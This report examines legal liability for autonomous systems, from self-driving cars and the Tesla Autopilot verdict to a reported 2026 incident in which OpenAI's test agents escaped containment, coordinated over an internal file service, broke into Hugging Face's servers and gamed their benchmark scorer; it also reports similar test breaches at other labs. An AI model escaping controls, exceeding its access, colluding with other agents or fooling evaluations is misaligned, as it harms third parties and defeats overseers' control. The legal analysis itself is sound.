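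The German parliament had little to change because the keeper's liability never depended on how anyone drove. In 2017 it doubled the limit on damages for death and injury to €10 million per accident when a car is under automated control. In 2021 it allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" can switch them off remotely and the keeper insures that person too. It gave manufacturers new technical duties but left their liability to the general law on defective products.

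The German rules are harder on the person in the driving seat than the British rules in two ways. Keeper liability does not cover injuries to people who were operating the vehicle, and on the usual reading this excludes a driver hurt while the system is in control. A German driver must also take over without being prompted if the system obviously can no longer cope, for example after a burst tyre. The British immunity has no such condition, so it is easier to apply, but it gives an alert user less legal reason to act before a takeover request.

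In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, for an illegal U-turn, but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026 police in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no set fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit. That seems a better deterrent than a ticket, since a few hundred dollars means little to such a company, while repeated notices could take its cars off the road. Crash victims must rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, though the company must show it can pay $5 million in damages.

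### Benavides v. Tesla

A car that steers itself but still needs a watchful driver falls outside most of these special rules. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system steering and controlling the speed. McGee was supposed to watch the road. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

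McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. At the trial in Miami in 2025, the plaintiffs accepted that he had been careless, but argued that Tesla shared the blame. Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and the plaintiffs said it had encouraged people to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026). Tesla pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and maintained that no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

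The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, and valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. In Florida each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that. Particle.news' *U.S. Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla in 2019 Autopilot Crash* divides this amount into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, all of which Tesla owed because such damages punish a defendant's own conduct. Tesla's total came to about $243 million.

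Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). It asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

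The case is now before a federal appeals court. According to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*, Tesla argues that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, but the plaintiffs dispute this. The cap would cut punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. In July 2026 a business lobby filed a brief, listed in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), objecting that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

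Partial automation splits liability because both the driver and the manufacturer could have prevented the crash. McGee could have looked up, and Tesla could have stopped Autopilot from working on that road. But the split can leave victims without full compensation. McGee's share of the losses was about $86 million, far more than most drivers or their insurers could pay. The British scheme would not have helped, because Autopilot needed monitoring and so the car was not "driving itself". The victims would have had to base their claims on McGee's negligence or a defect in the car.

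### Who can prevent a crash most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should usually put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a driver could prevent a $10,000 crash with $50 of extra care, while the manufacturer would have to spend $500 to prevent it. A driver who must pay for the crash has a reason to spend the $50, whereas a manufacturer that must pay may spend the $500 or raise its prices.

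In an ordinary car, the driver usually controls the easiest precautions, such as slowing down in the rain. When the car drives itself, the manufacturer writes the software that recognises rain and sets the car's speed. The manufacturer can also correct a mistake in thousands of cars with one update, which no driver could do. The owner still decides how far the car travels and whether to install updates, so it makes sense that the British exceptions cover neglected updates and tampering.

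Autopilot is a harder case because a driver can easily look up at any given moment, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, as the Tempe crash showed. A manufacturer can predict that some drivers will look away. Restricting the system to suitable roads may be easier than getting every driver to stay alert for years. A jury that divides the fault gives both the driver and the manufacturer a reason to take care, but this requires a long trial over each crash.

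Under the British and German schemes, the insurer pays first, but it cannot change the software. The manufacturer bears the cost only if the insurer proves a defect, or if higher premiums for crash-prone models drive buyers away. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) conclude that both countries' laws still leave inefficiency and uncertainty. They also argue that the choice between holding the owner or the producer liable influences which kind of automation companies develop. For example, if the driver pays whenever a person is supposed to be watching, a manufacturer has a reason to keep requiring supervision long after it is necessary.

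### Shavell's proposal

Shavell (2020) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that even strict liability for manufacturers may not make self-driving cars safe enough. His model assumes that every car drives itself and every accident involves two cars. If A's car and B's car collide and each owner loses $25,000, the accident costs society $50,000. The table gives the cost to A under three rules.

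| Rule | A's own loss after compensation | A's payment for B's loss | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | none | $25,000 |
| Each pays the other | none | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Each pays the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

When each pays the other, the payments cancel out and A faces the same cost as with no liability. A bears the full cost of the accident only when the damages go to the state.

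That affects which safety equipment A will buy. Suppose A has a one in a thousand chance of such a collision each year, so the expected cost to society is $50. A device that costs $30 a year would remove 80% of the risk and save society $40. Under either of the first two rules it saves A only $20, and A does without it. If A must pay the state, it saves A the full $40 and is worth buying. (The accident rate and the device are invented.)

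In Shavell's model, making manufacturers compensate victims doesn't solve the problem. Manufacturers pass their expected damages on to customers as a charge per mile, but those customers are compensated for their own losses, so an accident again costs each side $25,000. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the state instead. They would then have a reason to consider every precaution, including those a court could not easily judge, such as whether sensors should detect black ice.

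The charge per mile matters because people also cause accidents by travelling more. A rule based on fault can lead manufacturers to build safe cars, but their customers still bear only their own losses, so they may travel too much. Driverless cars can also add traffic while empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California.

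Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls Shavell's idea that owners should pay damages to the state so "outlandish" that lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He adds that if Shavell is right, liability law has been developing in the wrong direction for over two thousand years, because it is based on one party compensating another. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves against injury more cheaply than they can sue. He accepts that both owners would want to hide an accident, since together they would save $50,000, but expects the cars' electronic records to reveal it.

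The reply about insurance is weak for an uninsured pedestrian. If the rule applied to everybody, as Shavell thinks it could in principle, a woman hit by a robotaxi would receive no damages and might owe the state for the damage to the vehicle. He also accepts that ordinary strict liability gives fairly good incentives when one side suffers nearly all the harm. A legislature could therefore keep ordinary compensation for pedestrians and cyclists.

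The law could also keep compensation between car owners and add a fine. If A and B each compensated the other and then paid the state $25,000, each would bear $50,000 and both would receive damages. Wagner notes that Shavell himself suggested adding taxes or fines to damages in 1980. The fine would be politically difficult because it would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes a more conventional plan in which manufacturers would finance a national fund to compensate anyone their driverless cars injure. Victims would not have to bring a lawsuit over software. By Shavell's reasoning, the fund would do less to improve safety, especially if careful and careless manufacturers paid the same rate.

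### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo publishes the largest set of crash figures for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

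| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figures include every such crash involving its cars, regardless of who was at fault.

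An insurers' research body also found a large difference, using a stricter definition of a crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

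These comparisons have limits. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so they don't show how Waymo compares with the "careful and competent" driver that the British Act uses as its standard. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, and none of the cities has much snow. The mileage is also too small for a firm comparison of deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, and at that rate we would expect only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

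The results also cover only one company. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for the others because they don't publish their driverless mileage. A regulator who wants to know whether driverless cars in general are safer could start by requiring every company to report its driverless mileage.

### Whether stricter liability would delay safer cars

If driverless cars are as safe as Waymo's figures suggest, a rule that slows their arrival could injure more people than it protects. *Liability for Robots* argues that merely encouraging the switch to robots would probably cut accident costs dramatically. Waymo's figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles, so a rule that held back 100 million driverless miles would seem to cause about 310 more injury crashes.

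That estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven all 100 million miles. If the cars are empty for half of those miles, as in California, people would have driven only about 50 million. At the human rate, they would have had about 189 injury crashes, compared with 67 for the driverless cars, so the delay would still do serious harm by causing about 120 more.

But strict liability wouldn't necessarily cause much delay, because a company whose cars rarely crash would rarely have to pay. Suppose each injury crash leads to $100,000 in damages, and human drivers are legally at fault in half of their injury crashes (both figures are invented). Human drivers would then owe about $189,000 per million miles. Waymo would owe $67,000 even if it had to pay for every injury crash, including those that other people caused. Waymo would owe more than human drivers only if damages per crash were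 nearly three times as high for Waymo.

Punitive damages could have that effect. Tesla's total bill in the Benavides case was 5.7 times its share of the compensation. If such awards became routine, they would eliminate a safer car's advantage, but they are far from routine. Fortune reported that courts had dismissed many similar cases against Tesla and that the company had settled others. The driverless figures are also not evidence that the verdict was mistaken, because Autopilot relied on a driver and Waymo's cars do not.

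The objection is therefore weak against a rule that makes companies pay for the harm their cars do, and stronger against unpredictable punishment or a ban. It also depends on evidence that the machine is safer, which a new company whose cars have driven few miles cannot yet provide. Under strict liability, nobody has to decide beforehand whether the new company's cars are safer, because the company pays more if they turn out to be dangerous.

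### Which parts would work for other products

The vehicle rules rely on conditions that other dual-use products only partly meet. The table compares a self-driving car with the crop-spraying drone that picks its own targets and with the security-testing program.

| Condition | Self-driving car | Crop-spraying drone | Security-testing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Yes, driving on approved roads | Yes, spraying a marked field | Only if the company limits where it can go |
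| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Possible, such as damage per hectare | No agreed measure |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | In some countries | Generally no |
| Countable accidents | Yes, with reporting rules | Mostly, though spray can drift unseen | Poorly, since victims may not notice a break-in |

Much of the British scheme could apply to spraying drones. Germany already requires insurance for drones, so a legislature could require the insurer to compensate a neighbour whose bees were poisoned, and let it recover the money from the developer if the software was at fault. The main difficulty would be showing that the spray killed the bees.

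This approach would be harder to apply to the security-testing program. An insurer can price a car's risk from millions of recorded miles, but has no comparable record for software that chooses a different method for every network. Without compulsory insurance, there may be nobody with enough money to pay first. Shavell's proposal would work even less well, because it depends on records that make accidents hard to hide.

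Vehicle law also deals mainly with accidents, and deliberate attacks cause only a small part of the harm on the roads. In the invented example of the security-testing program, misuse caused about 99% of the harm. A rule that made an insurer or developer pay for accidents would cover almost none of that harm, unless it also made them pay for other people's crimes.

The handover rules would be easier to adapt. A supervisor of any autonomous machine could become responsible for its next action only after a clear warning and enough time to respond. Until then, the developer would be responsible for keeping the machine safe. That is difficult with a car at 70 miles per hour, which has to keep driving while it waits. A drone can usually hover or land, and the security-testing program can pause until the analyst has read the request.

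## Assigning liability when a software agent causes harm

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the agents, set their task and run the test they escaped from, so it was obvious which company to sue. It is harder to determine whether OpenAI is legally responsible for a break-in that nobody there ordered or, by its own account, knew about.

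### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has admitted most of the central facts. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using 898 problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see everything they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

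The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began leaving messages for one another on an internal file service. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents later joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also opened five customer datasets.

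The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring software would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

### What OpenAI knew

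OpenAI's own reports show that its staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the file service fails, and resumes testing within days |
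| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility |

OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. It also maintains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board.

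In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was, and Bonta accuses the company of withholding those details.

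The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out about the break-in. Bonta says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July. The difference would matter to a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care, although on either account OpenAI learned of the break-in days after it had ended.

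### Similar incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. One older model continued after identifying the target as real in its reasoning, while the newest model stopped.

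In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, an incident that *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) attributes to a configuration error.

These disclosures will make it harder for any developer to argue that a break-in during testing is unforeseeable. They also show that fault can be shared, since both Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the connection before the tests began.

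Liability law has little effect if victims don't know they have a claim. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. A law meant to make developers pay for such harm may therefore need to require them to tell the victims.

### The two California lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. LASST is not a prosecutor, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws.

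LASST seeks a court order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this would push the industry to change how it develops AI (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). But OpenAI denies having known about the break-in, so an order that forbids only knowing access might change very little. An order to isolate test systems and monitor them continuously would be easier to enforce.

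LASST must also show that it suffered a loss of its own. Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff but has not sued, so LASST relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. The staff's work must serve the organisation's existing mission and not just prepare for the lawsuit. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

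Bonta sued on 16 November. As Attorney General, he doesn't have to show a loss of his own. He also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, partly because he says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. That claim may be the simplest in either case, because people wrote the company's safety promises and a court can compare them with what the company did.

Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, a wrong that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. California used it against makers of lead paint, and in 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta likewise has evidence that OpenAI knew its models could be dangerous, including the company's own public warnings. He must still persuade a court that a handful of known break-ins threaten the public at large, whereas lead paint was already in many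 thousands of homes.

He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from both defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm, each. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counted instead, they would total $3.5 million. Neither sum is likely to influence a company of OpenAI's size, so the changes to its practices and the surrender of profits matter much more.

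OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta, by contrast, accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

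Both cases are at an early stage. Even if both succeed, neither is designed to compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

### The defence that the machine acted alone

LASST also relies on California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

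The rule removes one defense but does not make anyone liable. A claimant must still have a legal ground for suing, such as negligence or a defective product. Defendants in California can also present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people.

Suppose the security-testing program breaks into the payroll provider's server and the provider sues the developer. The developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the program to leave the customer's network, or that the customer had switched off the restriction that would have kept it there. Both arguments depend on the program having acted on its own, so autonomy remains relevant, even though the developer can no longer avoid liability just by showing that the program chose the server itself.

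This is probably the right division. If the rule also barred evidence about foreseeability, every negligence claim involving AI would come close to strict liability, whether it concerned a trivial spam filter or a hacking agent. The drawback is that the parties will argue about foreseeability instead. Bonta seems to have prepared for this, since he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" in his complaint.

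The rule may help LASST less than it appears to, because it covers harm to the plaintiff, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. OpenAI also doesn't need to blame its agents to defeat the hacking claim, since it can say that it did not know.

### Why "knowingly" is hard to prove

Hacking laws usually require a guilty state of mind. California's statute applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission, and the main federal statute generally requires intentional access. Someone who tells an agent to steal a hospital's records easily meets either test, even if the agent chooses which servers to break into. Liability is harder to assign when nobody gave such an instruction.

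The clearest statements of knowledge in the Hugging Face case came from the agents. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then continued. But a court can't convict software, and a language model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable.

OpenAI's employees can be convicted, but the evidence about what they knew is weaker. By the company's account, some of them had seen agents go online without permission, but nobody connected the agents with Hugging Face until 20 July. Having seen agents go online does not show that they knew an agent was inside a particular company's servers.

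LASST therefore argues that OpenAI's people either knew or were wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Wilful blindness looks difficult to prove on the published facts, because the staff who dismissed the June alert had looked into it and misjudged it. That may have been careless, but it was not an attempt to avoid the truth. The argument would become much stronger if internal messages showed that managers had limited monitoring because they feared what they would find.

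A criminal case would be harder still, because a prosecutor would have to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, while LASST only has to meet the lower civil standard. In the incidents at Anthropic, the company wrongly believed its models were offline, so it is hard to see who could be prosecuted for knowing access.

A legislature that wants criminal penalties could instead make it an offence to run dangerous tests without proper isolation, or to fail to report an escape. Prosecutors would then have to prove what managers knew about the test, which company records are likely to show. If the offence were too broad, though, companies might test their models less and release them with undiscovered dangers.

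### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuit

In September 2026, the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco federal court over a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The province accuses the company of failing to alert the authorities to the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*) and claims that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

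Here, unlike in the Hugging Face case, a person chose and carried out the harm. OpenAI can argue, much as the maker of an inert tool would, that the shooter's crime was an intervening act. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI does not weaken that argument, because OpenAI would be blaming the shooter rather than ChatGPT.

The province's case depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. American law rarely requires people to report somebody else's plans, but in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A court could extend this duty to a company that can read its users' conversations. But a therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while a chatbot company would have to decide which threats are real among an enormous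 number of users. A low threshold for reporting would send many innocent people's private conversations to the police.

That problem concerns what the company knew about a user, not how much its software did alone. A rule that increased liability as software became more autonomous would not help the province, even though many people died.

### Treating the agent as a product

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. These are usually separate parties, and courts will have to compare agents with something the law already covers to decide which of them should pay.

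The most obvious comparison is with a defective product, for which the manufacturer pays. That puts the cost on the company that can correct the fault for every customer. OpenAI's own investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating that involved tampering with their environment. If a product on sale behaved badly for that reason, a claimant would have good evidence of a design defect.

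American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim against the makers of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, treating the app as a product so far as the claim concerned its design. Product liability is also normally limited to things that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

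Proving a defect may be harder for an agent than for the brakes in the earlier example. An agent can do something harmful once in ten million tasks and still be better than any alternative. In many US states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Experts may have to retrain the defendant's model, or at least test it extensively, to show this.

### The European rules

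The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, removes some of the obstacles to holding companies liable. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. When judging whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale.

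The directive also covers misuse, which matters for dual-use technology. If a defect and a criminal's act together cause damage, the criminal's role doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. For example, a company that sold an agent with a security flaw would still owe full compensation if a hacker used the flaw to take control of the agent and cause damage. The victim must still prove the flaw, so the maker of a sound product would not be liable just because someone used it to commit a crime.

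The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. EU countries may also let a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defense that the maker of an unpredictable agent could try to use.

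A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. Under certain conditions, if a company had broken a duty of care, courts would have presumed that its fault caused what the AI did. That would have helped a claimant who could prove that a developer skipped a required test but could not trace how the omission led to a particular decision. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses in Europe harmed by somebody else's agent must therefore rely mainly on contract and national negligence law, which vary by country.

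### Treating the agent as an employee

An employer must pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It may have to pay even for conduct it prohibited. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver overturned a rival's bus by pulling across its path. His employer had told drivers not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he had been doing his job, though badly. By the same reasoning, a user would be liable if a software agent broke into another company's server to finish an assigned test, even if the user's instructions prohibited it.

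The best argument for this rule is that a business should not escape liability by replacing a person with a machine. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a version of this argument in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI systems lack intentions, the law should judge their actions by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. A company whose agent deletes a supplier's files would then owe the same as if a clerk had deleted them.

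This approach also answers a technical objection. An employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, but software has no legal duties and so can't commit one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading American summary of agency law, therefore treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. Judging the program's conduct by an objective standard avoids having to decide what, if anything, the program intended.

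The comparison also has practical weaknesses. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), points out that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and punishment, may not work on systems that make opaque decisions very quickly. An employee usually knows that breaking into a server could lead to dismissal or prison, but that threat may not deter a software agent. Kolt therefore treats liability as only one part of governing agents, alongside making their activity more visible.

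It is also unclear who the employer is. *Liability for AI Agents* (Maarten Herbosch, 2025) examines the position of people who use such agents. A small business that subscribes to an agent for a few dollars a month has little in common with an employer that interviews, trains and supervises its staff. The developer trained the agent and can change its behaviour overnight. If the law treated the developer like an independent contractor, the business would often owe nothing, because clients are usually not liable for such contractors' mistakes.

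### Treating the agent as a dangerous animal

The keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable if it injures somebody. Under the rule that Mukherjee and Chang cite, the owner of a domestic animal is liable only if they had reason to know it was unusually dangerous. Applied to software agents, either rule would let a court hold someone responsible without looking for a defect or an intention.

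The rule for domestic animals fits the Hugging Face case quite well. By early July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents go online without permission and had reason to know the agents might do it again. Their position was similar to that of a dog owner who has seen his dog jump the fence and chase a neighbour's sheep.

A dog's record of causing harm belongs to one animal, but a developer can copy a model a million times, retrain it and release it under a new name. Someone would have to decide whether the new version inherits the old one's record. If it does, the developer remains liable for faults it has corrected. If it doesn't, each update clears the record.

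A rule that bases liability on what a company knew may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went through old records, and under a strict version of the rule, that search would have increased its liability for similar incidents later. Including dangers that a company had "reason to know" about reduces this effect, since a company that ignored obvious signs could not claim ignorance. A legislature could also lower penalties for companies that report promptly.

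### Treating the test as an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts impose strict liability on some activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that training and deploying advanced AI systems should qualify. Weil adds that punitive damages should reflect the risk of disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

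The comparison with blasting rock works better for OpenAI's test than for most uses of agents. Only a few companies test powerful hacking models with reduced safeguards, and the other internet users they put at risk gain nothing directly from it. Like a blasting firm, OpenAI could be made to pay for the damage as a cost of doing business. Agents that book travel or write code are far too common to be treated the same way.

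Reasonable care might well have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and monitored them more closely, and Bonta argues that it should have done so earlier. If those precautions work, the proper claim is negligence. The usual American test for strict liability also requires a significant risk of physical harm, and stealing code does not physically injure anyone. A court might rule differently if an agent could reach a hospital's equipment or a power station.

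### Increasing the developer's share with autonomy

Soder, Smakman and colleagues propose shifting liability from the user towards the developer as an agent becomes more autonomous. They draw on the British rules for self-driving vehicles. A user who approves every step is like a driver, while one who only sets a goal is more like a passenger.

This follows from the argument that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. An analyst who approves each server before the security-testing program contacts it can stop the break-in by refusing. If the program picks its own servers, she may learn about the break-in only afterwards, while the developer could have limited which servers it could contact. A sliding share also gives developers a reason to offer useful controls, because they would pay less if users could check the agent's work.

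It could equally lead them to add approval buttons that users press without reading. Courts would then have to ask whether the user could really have prevented the harm, using something like the test for an effective supervisor.

The comparison with cars is also inexact, because a British regulator decides whether a car can drive itself safely before its user gains immunity, and nobody has made that decision for most agents. Agents' autonomy also varies with settings that the user controls. If a user switches off approvals to save time, it seems wrong to make the developer pay more because the agent has become more autonomous. A better rule would make the developer responsible for the range of settings it offers, and the user responsible for choosing one unsuited to the job.

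### Bills to expand or limit developers' liability

The AI LEAD Act, which US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would settle the argument about whether software is a product, but claimants would still have to prove a defect.

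The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing.

Lummis's bill makes sense if a doctor who knows the system's limits reads its suggestion and decides what to do, but less sense if an agent changes a prescription without the doctor's review. The bill's central assumption is that a trained person stands between the software and the client, so a drafter who borrowed from the bill could limit the liability protection to actions that a professional had reviewed.

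### One deletion under each rule

Suppose the security-testing program enters the payroll provider's server and deletes a year of wage records, which cost $80,000 to rebuild. The company that ran the program had told it only to find out whether an outsider could reach the customer records. The payroll provider has no contract with the program's developer and never agreed to the test.

| Rule | Who would probably pay | What could defeat the claim |
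|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company, the developer or both | The payroll firm can't identify a precaution they should have taken |
| US product liability | The developer | There was no defect, or the court doesn't count lost data as damaged property |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody | The directive excludes businesses and professional data |
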